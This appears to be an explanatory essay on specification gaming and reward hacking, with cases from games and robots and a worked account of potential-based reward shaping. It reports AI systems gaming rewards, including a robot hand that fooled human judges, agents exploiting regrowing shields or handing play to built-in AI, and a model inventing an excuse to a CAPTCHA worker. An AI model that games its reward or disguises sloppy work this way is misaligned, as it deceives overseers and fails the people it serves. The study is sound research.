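# Proxy objectives that reward the appearance of success

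## What it means to reward the appearance of success

Employers, teachers and engineers often have no practical way to reward the result they want, so they reward something measurable that usually goes with it. The person or machine being rewarded may then learn to score well on the measure without producing the result. AI researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. Writers on management described it decades ago in offices, universities and armies.

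Take a footballer whose club credits him for every pass he receives. He can play in one of two ways. He can drop back towards his own midfield, collect short passes and return them. Or he can run behind the opposing defence, where fewer passes reach him but more of them lead to a shot. The numbers here are fictional:

| What the player does | Passes he receives per match | Expected team goals per match |
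|---|---|---|
| Drops back to collect and return short passes | 40 | 0.8 |
| Runs behind the defence | 12 | 1.5 |

"Expected team goals" means the average over many such matches. The club gives the player more credit for dropping back than for making the runs, by 40 to 12. Dropping back keeps him visibly busy, and the statistics reflect this, but it lowers the team's expected goals by 0.7 a match, nearly half of what it could score. The manager wants goals and so prefers the runs.

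Adding goals to the scheme would not necessarily fix it. Suppose the club also credits the player with the value of ten received passes for each team goal. Dropping back then earns 40 + 8 = 48 and running behind earns 12 + 15 = 27, so he still drops back. With these numbers, running behind earns more only if a goal counts for more than 40 passes.

The footballer is only an illustration, but *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995, updating a 1975 article) describes a close parallel in college basketball. A player who passes to teammates instead of shooting compiles unimpressive scoring statistics and has less chance of a professional career as a result. Kerr's tally favours shooting and the footballer's favours receiving, but both leave out the team's result. Kerr gave no figures, so the case rests on its plausibility.

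### The parts of the example

The player is the *agent*, which is whatever acts and collects the reward. An agent can also be a program or a robot. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and each row of the table summarises one. The *reward function* assigns a number to what the agent does, here one credit per pass received. Passes received are the *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the *intended goal*, which is what the manager wants to happen, whether or not anyone has written it down.

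Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the policies that collect the most. A program in the footballer's position would try both kinds of movement, collect about 40 credits from dropping back and 12 from the other, and drop back more and more often. It never uses the column of goals in its calculation. It also doesn't need to understand the manager's wishes or defy them, though a human player might understand them and still drop back.

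Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from Georgetown University, distinguish three levels: the task the designer wants done, the proxy the designer writes down, and what the system then does. Their example is compulsory training. Leadership wants employees to understand a topic, so it requires them to attend a session once a year. The attendance register can be accurate even though the employees mostly ignore the session.

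The top level is the hardest to identify from outside. Kerr warned that some rewarders may have been getting the behaviour they wanted, whatever they claimed. A club owner who sells tickets on patient possession play might be content with 40 short passes. Anyone who says that an agent has gamed its reward therefore has to say what the intended goal was and who held it. Even "expected team goals" is a proxy for winning, though a close one.

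### Why designers use proxies

One reason is that success can be too rare to learn from. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) built a simulated team for RoboCup, a robot football competition. They used genetic programming, which keeps a population of programs and breeds new ones from those that score best. Programs that can barely play will hardly ever score a goal, so a rule that counted only goals or wins would rank nearly all of them equal and give little basis for choosing which to breed. Andre and Teller therefore also gave credit for getting near the ball and for kicking it. (In an often-told story, a robot player given credit for contact with the ball learned to keep touching it.) They scaled the credits so that each achievement outweighed all the lesser ones combined, with wins ranked highest and goals second. The footballer's club failed to do this when it made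 a goal worth ten passes.

The computer game NetHack poses the same difficulty. To win, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Finds A Way* that a program can easily detect a win, but wins are too rare to learn from. Researchers commonly train on the game's score instead, which rises with monsters killed and gold collected. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

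Success can also come too late to reward. Kerr's list of follies includes the firm that hopes for long-term growth but rewards quarterly earnings. Other goals are hard to put into words or formulas at all. Rudner and Toner imagine a robot that has to move a mug within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The designer might specify a required distance from other objects, plus penalties for slowness and for putting the mug in the wrong place, but each of those terms can miss something. An appropriately polite tone of conversation, an example from Dharna and colleagues, is even harder to specify.

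Employers also reward some parts of a job partly because they are easier to see. Kerr observed that publications are easier to demonstrate than good teaching, and universities reward professors almost entirely for publications.

Using a proxy can still be reasonable. Rudner and Toner point out that much of the fastest progress in machine learning came on tasks with good enough proxies. A program that misclassifies few images in a fixed, labelled set tends to do well on other images too, and nobody has found a direct way to reward "classify any image correctly".

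### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

The club may have based its scheme on a sound observation. Players who find space receive more passes, so passes received and goals may well have risen together in last season's records, when nobody was trying to raise the count. Once the club pays for passes, players have a reason to collect them where they are plentiful and useless, and the number of passes is no longer a reliable guide to goals. This is Goodhart's law, which Dharna and colleagues give in its common form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is a rule of thumb and doesn't specify how quickly or how badly a measure fails, or whether every measure does.

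*Specification gaming*, a Google DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), gives the standard definition of the resulting behaviour. It defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its everyday example is a student who gets the right answers by copying another's homework and learns nothing. A case must meet both halves of the definition. The footballer's case does, because he delivers exactly what the club pays for but the goals do not come.

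Krakovna and colleagues attribute the problem to the specification, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They argue that a better algorithm can make the problem worse, because it may find an intricate way to meet the stated objective that a weaker one would miss. The problem is usually called "reward hacking" when the agent is a system that trains on a reward or is scored by one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) makes the idea precise by calling a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, a test that the footballer's tally fails.

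A surprising way of meeting an objective is gaming only if it fails to achieve the intended result. Krakovna and colleagues place undesirable solutions on the same spectrum as a famous move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move startled human experts and proved pivotal. They admit that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. If dropping back had pulled a defender out of position and lifted the team to 1.9 goals, the manager would have called it a discovery. The player's movements would look the same in either case, so only the goals could show whether it was gaming. Establishing that gaming took place therefore requires reporting the intended result as well as the proxy score.

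### Counted and judged proxies

The number of passes a player receives is a *counted proxy*, a tally of events. If the club instead pays him according to a scout's rating of his contribution, that rating is a *judged proxy*, a human or machine evaluator's verdict on what the evaluator can see. Kerr's opening remark that people and animals seek to do "or at least pretend to do" whatever brings a reward applies to both kinds of proxy.

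When a proxy is a count, an agent can raise the count without accomplishing more of what it was meant to measure. Rudner and Toner repeat a newspaper account of a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish by bringing litter to its handler. The dolphin stowed litter in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces to trade. It was still delivering real litter, but each delivery was worth less, and the number of deliveries didn't reflect that.

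When the proxy is a person's judgment, the agent can improve its score by changing what that person sees. The footballer might sprint whenever play comes near the scout's seat, call for passes he could not use, and turn up at the edge of every attack. Dharna and colleagues recount a similar case from a 2017 experiment, in which people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it had grasped an object. They saw only one angle, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it.

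This difference determines what an overseer should do next. The footballer's tally is accurate, and the manager can see the problem by watching a match, so he has to count something else or weight the tally differently. With a judged proxy, the record itself may be false, and reviewing the same footage may not help because the agent has learned to arrange what it shows. The judge needs a better view, or a check that the agent cannot influence. In the grasping experiment, the researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to estimate, and they reported that this stopped that particular trick.

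A machine can also judge success by appearance. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a cleaning robot on a floor of 25 squares, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. A sensor counts the squares that do not read as dirty. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. Osei first wrote two fixed programs by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The one that covered dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor and disposed of nothing. The one that carried dirt to the bin scored 23.9 and disposed of 3.6 units on average. The sensor's score is a count, but it counts squares that look clean, including dirty squares covered by a rug.

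Osei then trained a learning program on the sensor's score alone. It finished with a score of 23 and no dirt in the bin. An idle robot would have scored 20, because 20 squares were clean at the start. Covering dirt takes one action while disposing of it takes several, so the program may have failed to learn disposal partly because trial and error seldom finds it. The training also used only one fixed layout. The hand-written programs are stronger evidence, because they show that the sensor gives nearly the same score to a clean floor as to one where the dirt is covered.

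Language model training uses both kinds of proxy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists human annotations, labels from other AI systems and programmatic checks as sources of reward. The annotations and labels are verdicts, while a check such as the number of software tests passed is closer to a count. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports, from its author's own experience, that current systems often make their output look good when the work is sloppy or incomplete, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

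### Three other failures

Some failures look like specification gaming but have a different cause, most obviously lack of skill. A footballer who makes the right runs and then miscontrols the ball also fails to produce goals, but he has not found an easier way to earn his credits. Better coaching would help him, whereas it would only make the pass collector more efficient at collecting passes.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from the right reward. Suppose the club pays only for team goals, and the player spends a season beside a winger whose crosses produce most of them. He learns to follow the winger. When a new winger arrives who never crosses, the player still follows him, and the team scores less and his pay falls. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it as an agent pursuing, after training, goals that conflict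 with those the training objective encoded. The paper reserves the term "reward hacking" for an agent that does well on the proxy reward and poorly on the true one.

Finally, an agent may tamper with the reward record, as the footballer would if he opened the club's spreadsheet and typed in 60. Krakovna and colleagues count tampering among the challenges of specification gaming, while *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, treats tampering and specification gaming as related but distinct. The distinction is useful in practice because improving what the club counts would not stop the player from editing the spreadsheet.

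## Reported cases from games and robots

Many well-known examples of specification gaming are stories that researchers tell about their own programs. A researcher trains a program on a score and the score rises, but the researcher then finds that the program has been doing something useless. A complete account covers what the researcher wanted, what earned the reward, what the program did, how someone noticed and what fixed the problem, but few accounts are complete. Most of the examples come from computer games and simulated robots, where a program can practise easily and its failures hurt nobody.

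### A soccer program that kept touching the ball

One program was meant to play soccer, but its makers rewarded it for touching the ball. It learned to go to the ball, stay beside it and touch it as often as possible. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list maintained by Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, includes the case and describes the player as a robot that vibrates against the ball.

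A reward for each kick favors light taps over hard kicks, because a tap leaves the ball within reach, while a hard kick makes the player run after it. In Andre and Teller's simulated RoboCup team, each player's program ran once every 100 milliseconds and chose a turn, a dash or a kick. If such a player earned one credit per kick and could tap the ball without losing it, it could collect up to 600 credits a minute. A player that shot at goal and needed five seconds to recover the ball each time would collect 12, even though it would be the only one of the two that could score a goal.

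Retellings of the ball-touching episode usually attribute it to Andre and Teller, but Krakovna's list cites Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. That paper is a theoretical study of reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for intermediate steps, and its abstract already describes some of the "bugs" in shaping as well known. Andre and Teller's account of their team, published the same year, doesn't mention the episode. They gave credit for kicking, but ranked goals so far above it that tapping the ball could not have been rewarded as highly as scoring.

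The story may describe an earlier version of the team. Andre and Teller explain why someone might be tempted to reward contact with the ball. Their method was very slow to learn to run to the ball and kick it reliably, so they supplied simple starting routines for both. But they don't say how anyone noticed the tapping, or whether goals were ranked above kicks in response to it, so the example that best matches the footballer is one of the most thinly documented.

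### The bicycle that rode in circles

The bicycle case is better documented because the researchers described it themselves. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train a program to balance a simulated bicycle and steer it to a goal 1,000 metres away, learning both skills at the same time. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away.

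Randløv and Alstrøm described a bicycle that went in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres "around the starting point", and added that the reward function rewarded this. Klassen (2016) quotes their description in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides.

On each lap, the bicycle spends half its time getting closer to the goal and half getting further away. If we simplify by assuming that each metre of approach earned one credit, a circle with a radius of 20 metres would earn about 40 credits a lap, and one with a radius of 50 metres about 100. Riding straight to the goal would earn 1,000 credits for approach, but only once. The bicycle could match that with 25 laps of the small circle or 10 of the large one, then earn more by continuing to circle. A steady turn may also have been easier for a beginner to hold than a straight line, so the reward may not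 be the only cause of the circling.

The natural fix is to deduct as much for each metre the program moves away from the goal as it gains for each metre it moves closer, so that a full lap earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping rewards built on this principle leave the best policy unchanged. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got a bicycle to its goal, making this one of the few early cases that ended in success.

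### Targets, shields and monsters that come back

Designers often build repetition into computer games. Targets reappear, opponents heal and new monsters arrive, which keeps the game interesting for people. A program that is rewarded for each of these can stay in one place and keep collecting credit.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, gives an example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. According to the post, most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect finishing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark of how well programs learn to race.

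The trained boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course in the normal way.

The 20 percent is a difference in game score and does not measure how well the program raced. Anyone who read only the benchmark results would have concluded that the program raced better than people. Clark and Amodei do not describe how the behavior was discovered, but the fires and collisions in their account suggest that somebody watched the boat.

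They also report no repair. They proposed three possible ones:

- A program could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the course.
- People could rate the program's runs. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling.
- A program could train on many similar games and work out that races are usually for finishing.

They doubted the last proposal because a program might learn from many racing games that leaving the road carries little penalty, then apply that lesson where a car leaving the road would do real damage. The second proposal replaces a score with a person's judgment, but a program can learn to satisfy that judgment without doing the task, as the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object shows.

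Dharna and colleagues draw a more general lesson from the boat. The program would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had no lagoon. Rewarding a player for collecting items along a path can be a sensible way to encourage it to follow the path, as long as collected items don't reappear. If they do, the same rule rewards the player for staying in one place. Inspecting the reward function would not distinguish the two situations, because they differ only in how the game works.

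Regrowing shields caused the same trouble in StarCraft II, a war game between two armies. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues built a set of small battles from it to test whether programs could cooperate, with a separate learning agent controlling each unit. They wanted the agents to coordinate their attacks and defeat the enemy quickly. To guide the agents during a battle, they rewarded damage to the enemy's hit points and shield points. But the shields of the Protoss, one of the game's factions, recover over time.

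The agents learned to leave damaged Protoss units alive, wait for their shields to recover and attack them again. Suppose a unit has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, and destroying it earns 150 credits for damage. If the agents deplete only the shield and let it recover, they can earn another 50 credits each time they deplete it again, because the unit is still alive. Samvelyan himself gave this account to Dharna and colleagues, who report that a patch ended the exploit but do not describe the patch.

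Agents in the same set of battles also learned to run out of the area where the test software controlled them. StarCraft II's fairly competent built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle for them. Jakob Foerster, another of the researchers, recalled that the rewards were rising and the team thought training was going to plan until they looked at what the agents were doing. These agents had no shaping rewards, so removing the credit for damage would not have helped. The researchers changed the software so that the built-in player could no longer take over.

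The two exploits needed different repairs because only one of the rewards was badly chosen. Rewarding damage was a poor way to encourage a quick victory. It was reasonable to reward success in battle, but the agents earned that reward by getting someone else to fight.

The NetHack agents that stayed on the early levels to kill monsters are a less clear-cut case, because the game's score also rewarded going deeper. Krakovna's list includes a similar but simpler case from the Atari game Elevator Action, in which the agent stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy over and over for a small reward each time.

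Dharna and colleagues treat the camping as a failure of the score, and the agent clearly did not make the progress that the score was meant to encourage. But staying near the top can be sensible for a weak player, who may die quickly on the lower levels, so the agent might have stayed there even if its reward measured progress perfectly. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train the same agent on a reward for depth alone and see how far down it got. The boat is a clearer case of a faulty score, because it scored higher than it could have by finishing the race.

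### The Oracle that was not there

A later NetHack agent found a different kind of loophole, in the test for success itself. Martin Klissarov and colleagues gave their agent the task of finding the Oracle, a unique character several levels down. Reaching the Oracle takes combat, planning and careful use of supplies, so they considered it a good test of learning to play well. They used a language model's judgments of what looks like progress in NetHack to build a reward model, a learned program that supplies rewards during training. Separately, the game environment signalled success when the symbol for the Oracle appeared next to the agent.

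The agent succeeded in 40 percent of attempts at a task on which earlier methods had often failed. The researchers found that it was spending its time on the first level looking for a monster called a yellow mold. It killed the mold and ate it, which in NetHack causes hallucinations. While the character hallucinates, every monster on the screen changes its appearance at random on each turn. Often, a monster beside the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the environment recorded a success.

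Because appearances changed at random, the agent needed only to find a mold, eat it and stay near another monster until that monster looked like the Oracle. If, for illustration, the game chose each appearance from 400 equally likely ones, a monster next to the agent would have a 1 in 400 chance of looking like the Oracle on any one turn. Over 400 turns, the chance of this happening at least once would be 1 − (399/400)<sup>400</sup>, or about 63 percent.

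This loophole is more like the cleaning robot covering dirt with a rug than the boat hitting targets for points. The boat hit its targets as many times as the score recorded, whereas the NetHack environment recorded meetings with the Oracle that had not taken place, because it checked for a symbol that normally appears only when the Oracle is there. Fixing this would require confirming that the character beside the agent was the real Oracle, or at least that the agent was not hallucinating, rather than counting successes more carefully. Dharna and colleagues do not report whether anyone made such a change. They also do not break down the 40 percent, so it is unclear how often the agent reached the real Oracle.

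Programs had attempted this task before without finding the trick. Klissarov and colleagues suspected that their reward model had made the agent a better explorer, so it encountered rarer features of the game. That is a guess about a single case, but it suggests that a test may contain a loophole that a stronger program could find even if several weaker ones did not.

### A kick out of play

Google Research Football is a simulated football game used to train programs. In one exercise, an attacker has to score against a lone goalkeeper. An entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* describes an attacker that kicked the ball out of play instead. The goalkeeper, as the only opponent, had to leave the goal to take the throw-in, which gave the attacker a clear shot.

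This is the only case here in which the agent may have done exactly what its designers asked, though at first it looks like the most blatant trick. The attacker gets its credit by scoring, while the footballer who collects passes gets credit even as his team loses goals. If the intended goal was to put the ball in the net, the attacker's behaviour is surprising but not a trick.

The answer changes if the designers meant the exercise as practice in beating a goalkeeper. In a full match, another player would take the throw and the goalkeeper would stay in goal, so the attacker would have learned nothing useful. The entry gives the objective as scoring against the goalkeeper one-on-one, which can support either reading, though designers would normally reward the scoring. On the available evidence, the case belongs with the surprises. The entry cites a conference presentation and doesn't include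 a scoring rate, an account of how anyone noticed the behavior, or a fix.

Andre and Teller's team is a cleaner example of a welcome surprise. While playing against the 1997 RoboCup champions, it evolved an offside trap, in which defenders position themselves so that the opposing attackers are offside. At the 1998 competition, the trap earned it a draw against the much stronger team that won its group. Nobody had programmed the trap, and Andre and Teller were evidently pleased with it because it produced a result they wanted. Even with the trap, seventeen teams finished above theirs.

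### What case reports can show

One reliable report is enough to establish that specification gaming happens. The CoastRunners post is reliable because the people who ran the experiment described it under their own names, in the year they did the work, and reported both the score and the behaviour that produced it. The boat's behaviour in the lagoon shows that a high score in a racing game does not require good racing.

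These reports are also useful for identifying mechanisms. The boat, the bicycle and the StarCraft agents all earned credit for something they could undo, or wait for the game to undo, and then do again. A designer can check a new reward function for this before training. The case of the hallucinating NetHack agent suggests also checking whether the signal for success can appear when success has not occurred.

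We cannot tell from these reports how common such failures are. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many reward functions researchers have tried and how many worked as intended. Clark and Amodei included CoastRunners in a benchmark of racing games, but their post covers only CoastRunners, where the proxy failed. They also wrote in the post that imperfect proxies often work well. People seldom write up reward functions that worked, or ones that failed in uninteresting ways, such as when a robot learned to stand still.

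Krakovna's list shows how the selection works. A copy from 2024 has about 60 entries, and anyone can propose another through an online form. Many entries cite research papers, but others cite YouTube videos, a comment on a technology forum or, in one case, a tweet. In the tweet, a man described connecting a learning program to his robot vacuum cleaner to teach it to move around without bumping into things. He rewarded speed and discouraged hits on the bumper sensors, and the machine learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. The story is plausible and includes an explanation for the behavior, but readers have only the tweet as evidence. The list sometimes notes doubts about a case. Its entry on an agent that made a key reappear in the game Montezuma's Revenge includes a warning that this may be an intended feature of the game.

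A systematic check would inspect every reward function in a defined set, not only those that produced amusing failures. Knox, Allievi and colleagues did something close to this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They devised eight simple sanity checks, applied them to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars, and found flaws in nearly all of them. This suggests that faulty rewards are common, but it does not give a rate of specification gaming, because a program can train on a flawed reward without ever learning to exploit it.

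Stories also change as people repeat them. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle circled its starting point, but in Krakovna's list it circles the goal. A reader of the list would think the bicycle rode the kilometre to the goal and failed only at the last step, when in fact it stayed close to where it began. The list also describes the soccer player as a robot, though Andre and Teller's players existed only in a simulator.

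Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, tried to fix some of these problems in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection published in August 2026. It contains 26 accounts of work by more than 100 researchers, and follows an earlier collection by Joel Lehman and others that focused on programs that evolve. Sixteen of the accounts use previously undocumented descriptions from the scientists involved. The other ten draw on researchers' public papers, posts and interviews, and Dharna and colleagues wrote to some of those researchers to clarify details or obtain new ones. They separate the researchers' own words from their commentary, list the source of every account and keep a public repository to which others can add.

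In 2023, news reports described the language model GPT-4 as having hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. Dharna and colleagues consulted the testers' own report and found that, contrary to the news reports, the idea of hiring a worker came from the researchers. The researchers also provided the account for doing so and operated the website on the model's behalf. The model did make up the excuse it gave the worker, a vision impairment, without being told to.

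First-hand accounts can also include the parts that retellings leave out. Peter Whidden wanted a program to explore the world of the game Pokémon Red, so he rewarded it for reaching screens that looked unlike any it had seen. The program left the first room and then got stuck in one part of the starting town. Whidden found that the animated water, flowers and people walking about there kept producing new combinations on the screen, each of which earned a reward. He raised the amount by which a screen had to differ to count as new, and the program went on to explore the rest of the map. His account has all five parts of a complete story, including evidence that the repair worked.

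These checks compare each story with the memories of people who were there. They are much weaker than rerunning an experiment, and memories can be vague about details. Dharna and colleagues place the StarCraft agents' escape from the controlled area after the patch for the shield exploit, while Foerster recalls it from the "first experiments" without shaping rewards, so the order is uncertain. The collection also contains at least one error. It describes CoastRunners as an Atari game, but OpenAI's post shows a web game that its researchers ran through a software platform called Universe. The error does not affect the lesson about the lagoon, but the writers made it even though they had quoted from the post.

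The collection is no better a guide than Krakovna's list to how often such failures occur. Dharna and colleagues chose accounts because they were surprising, and included successes such as AlphaGo's famous move alongside the failures. Six of the 26 accounts appear under the heading of exploiting reward and score functions, a proportion that reflects the editors' choices. The 26 do not include the soccer program, the bicycle or the kick out of play, so the closest match to the footballer is still a story without a first-hand account.

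## Rewards for intermediate steps: when they change the best strategy

Designers use reward shaping, which means adding bonuses for intermediate steps, to help a program find the best strategy sooner. Some bonuses only speed up the search, but others change which strategy is best. A short calculation shows how a bonus for touching the ball can make tapping it endlessly, as the soccer program did, the best strategy.

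### What a touch is worth

Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight. The *discount factor*, written γ, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 20 steps counts as 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.82. This discount works like a 1 percent chance at every step that play stops and the player earns nothing more. Discounting also keeps the total reward finite when play could go on forever.

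Consider a player who can score after 20 steps. A goal is worth 1 and ends play. The designer adds 0.1 for each touch of the ball, and the player can manage a touch every second step. If he never shoots and goes on touching the ball for ever, his discounted total is

0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99<sup>2</sup> + 0.1 × 0.99<sup>4</sup> + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 5.0

If he scores, the goal contributes about 0.82 and ten touches on the way contribute at most 1.0, so his total is at most 1.82, or 1.73 if the touches are discounted too. The loop gives a much higher total, so a program that searches well for the highest total will choose it.

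A player about to shoot is choosing between the goal and an endless supply of touches worth 5.0 from that moment on. Shooting is the better choice only if the goal is worth more than 5.0, or 50 touches. That threshold rises steeply with the discount factor, so a bonus that is harmless for a short-sighted learner can be ruinous for a far-sighted one. At γ = 0.9 the loop is worth only about 0.53, and the player shoots. At γ = 0.999 it is worth about 50, so the goal would have to be worth more than 500 touches.

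The loop is also worth more than scoring partly because a goal ends play. If play restarted after each goal and the player could score again every 21 steps, collecting his ten touches each time, scoring would be worth about 9.1, more than the loop. A designer who tested the bonus in full matches might see no problem until it was used in a training exercise that stops at the first goal.

### Bonuses that cancel out

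Ng, Harada and Russell found a kind of bonus that cannot cause this trouble. The designer first gives every situation, or *state*, a number called its potential and written Φ. The potential is a guess at how promising the state is. When the player moves from state s to state s', he receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

F rewards the agent for moving to a state with a higher Φ, the designer's estimate of how promising a state is, and penalizes it for moving to a state with a lower Φ. The theorem states that adding F to the original reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever values the designer chose for Φ.

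The proof adds up the bonuses along any path. Call the states s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and so on. With discounting, the bonuses come to

[γΦ(s<sub>1</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>)] + γ[γΦ(s<sub>2</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>1</sub>)] + γ<sup>2</sup>[γΦ(s<sub>3</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>2</sub>)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s<sub>1</sub>) and the second contains −γΦ(s<sub>1</sub>), which cancel. The γ<sup>2</sup>Φ(s<sub>2</sub>) terms cancel in the same way, and so do the later ones, so after T moves only γ<sup>T</sup>Φ(s<sub>T</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>) is left. If the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms goes to zero as T grows. That leaves −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>), which depends on where the player starts but not on what he does. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the policies keep their order. Klassen points out that this holds for the second-best policies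 too.

In the football example, let Φ be 0.1 when the player is touching the ball and 0 otherwise, and start him away from the ball. Reaching the ball earns 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099. Leaving it on the next step gives −0.1, which is −0.099 after one step's discount. Each touch therefore adds nothing, and the endless loop is worth 0. Standing on the ball is also worth 0, because the player gets 0.099 on arrival and then −0.001 at every step he stays, which adds up to −0.099 after discounting. Scoring is still worth 0.82, so the player should score.

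*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that a move within a cycle can carry a positive bonus, contrary to the common claim that a cycle produces no shaping reward at all. However, no policy can raise its total by going round the cycle, which removes the incentive that led the bicycle to ride in circles.

Leaving γ out of the formula can change the best strategy. Suppose a designer uses Φ(s') − Φ(s) as the reward and sets the potential of touching the ball at 2. A player who reaches the ball and stays there receives 2 and never loses it. If he holds the ball and then scores, he receives the 2, loses it when play ends and receives 1 for the goal. The total is about 1.18 after discounting, so holding the ball is better than scoring. With γ restored, the player loses 0.02 for each step he keeps the ball, and holding it is no longer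 better.

Researchers have applied the idea to language models that reason in steps, where a separate reward for each step could otherwise encourage extra steps. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) sets the potential to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the reasoning will end in a correct answer. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, so most of the scores cancel and a longer answer doesn't accumulate more of them. The model's return from a step still includes that step's own score, so this method is not fully neutral, and a step that merely looks good to the scorer can still be rewarded.

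### What can go wrong with any other bonus

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any bonus on moves between states that does not have this form can make a worse policy the best one in some environment. (Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number is harmless.) To see why in a simplified case without discounting, suppose two routes lead from midfield to the penalty area, and the bonuses along them add up to 0.3 on the left and 0.1 on the right. If the true reward favours the right-hand route by 0.1, the bonuses reverse the choice. Bonuses avoid this for every possible true reward only if all routes between the same two states carry the same total bonus. The total then depends only on the end points, so it equals a difference of potentials.

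The converse means that other bonuses have no general guarantee, though some may still be harmless. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* add that the original proof makes assumptions about how states can follow one another, and that Jenner and colleagues proved a similar result from weaker assumptions in 2022. A designer who knows the environment well may be able to show that a particular bonus is safe there. Without such an argument, each addition is a risk, and the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes every extra shaping component as something new for a policy to exploit.

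### What the theorem does not protect

The theorem compares finished policies, but a program still in training hasn't reached the best one. The footballer's first touch gives a reward of 0.099, and a program that has just tried it may not yet have learned about the negative reward for leaving the ball. If training stops early, the program may still be tapping the ball.

Many learning programs keep a running estimate of what each action is worth in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one without them whose estimates start at the potential. The bonuses therefore act as initial estimates of which states are good, which save time if they are accurate and otherwise have to be unlearned. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence holds for learners that store their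 estimates in a table and choose actions by comparing them, and that it may not extend to neural networks.

The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy, because the learner then has almost nothing left to work out. Ng and colleagues approximated this in a square grid where the program had to walk from one corner to the opposite one. Each attempted move succeeded 80 percent of the time and otherwise went in a random direction, so they used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential. They reported that this substantially reduced learning time. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the same theorem to use guidance from a model that may be wrong, because errors in the potential don't change how policies rank. The potential can also change during training.

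The bonus subtracts each state's potential on the next move, but an end state has no next move. If touching the ball again has a potential of 2, but the formula now includes γ, a player who is on the ball when training stops after 21 steps keeps 0.99<sup>21</sup> × 2, or about 1.62. That is nearly twice what he would get for scoring. Setting the potential of every end state to zero fixes this, because the last move then subtracts any potential still outstanding.

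*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that researchers very often split training into episodes of limited length, and credits Grześ (2017) with showing that this can change the best policy. The paper still leaves the final potentials in place, accepting a weaker guarantee in exchange for faster learning. This trade is defensible if someone later checks the policy against the original reward.

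The theorem also takes the original reward as given. The boat that circled in the lagoon was collecting the game's own points, so circling would have remained its best policy under potential-based bonuses. *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem from the development of its simulator. The team tried giving the program an action that switched which defender it controlled. Policies tended to use it to hand players back to the simulator's built-in AI, and the team removed it. A goal earned the same reward whether the policy or the built-in AI controlled the players, so a bonus that left the best policy unchanged would not have helped.

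Designers sometimes add reward terms because they want a different best policy. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) describes a simulated goalkeeper rewarded for saves. Human goalkeepers have to conserve energy, but the program had unlimited stamina and could save more shots by moving more. With advice from a professional goalkeeper, the developers added a reward for staying near the middle line and penalties for needless movement. They did not want extra saves from a keeper that no longer looked human, so a bonus that left the best policy unchanged would have failed.

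### Ranking the rewards

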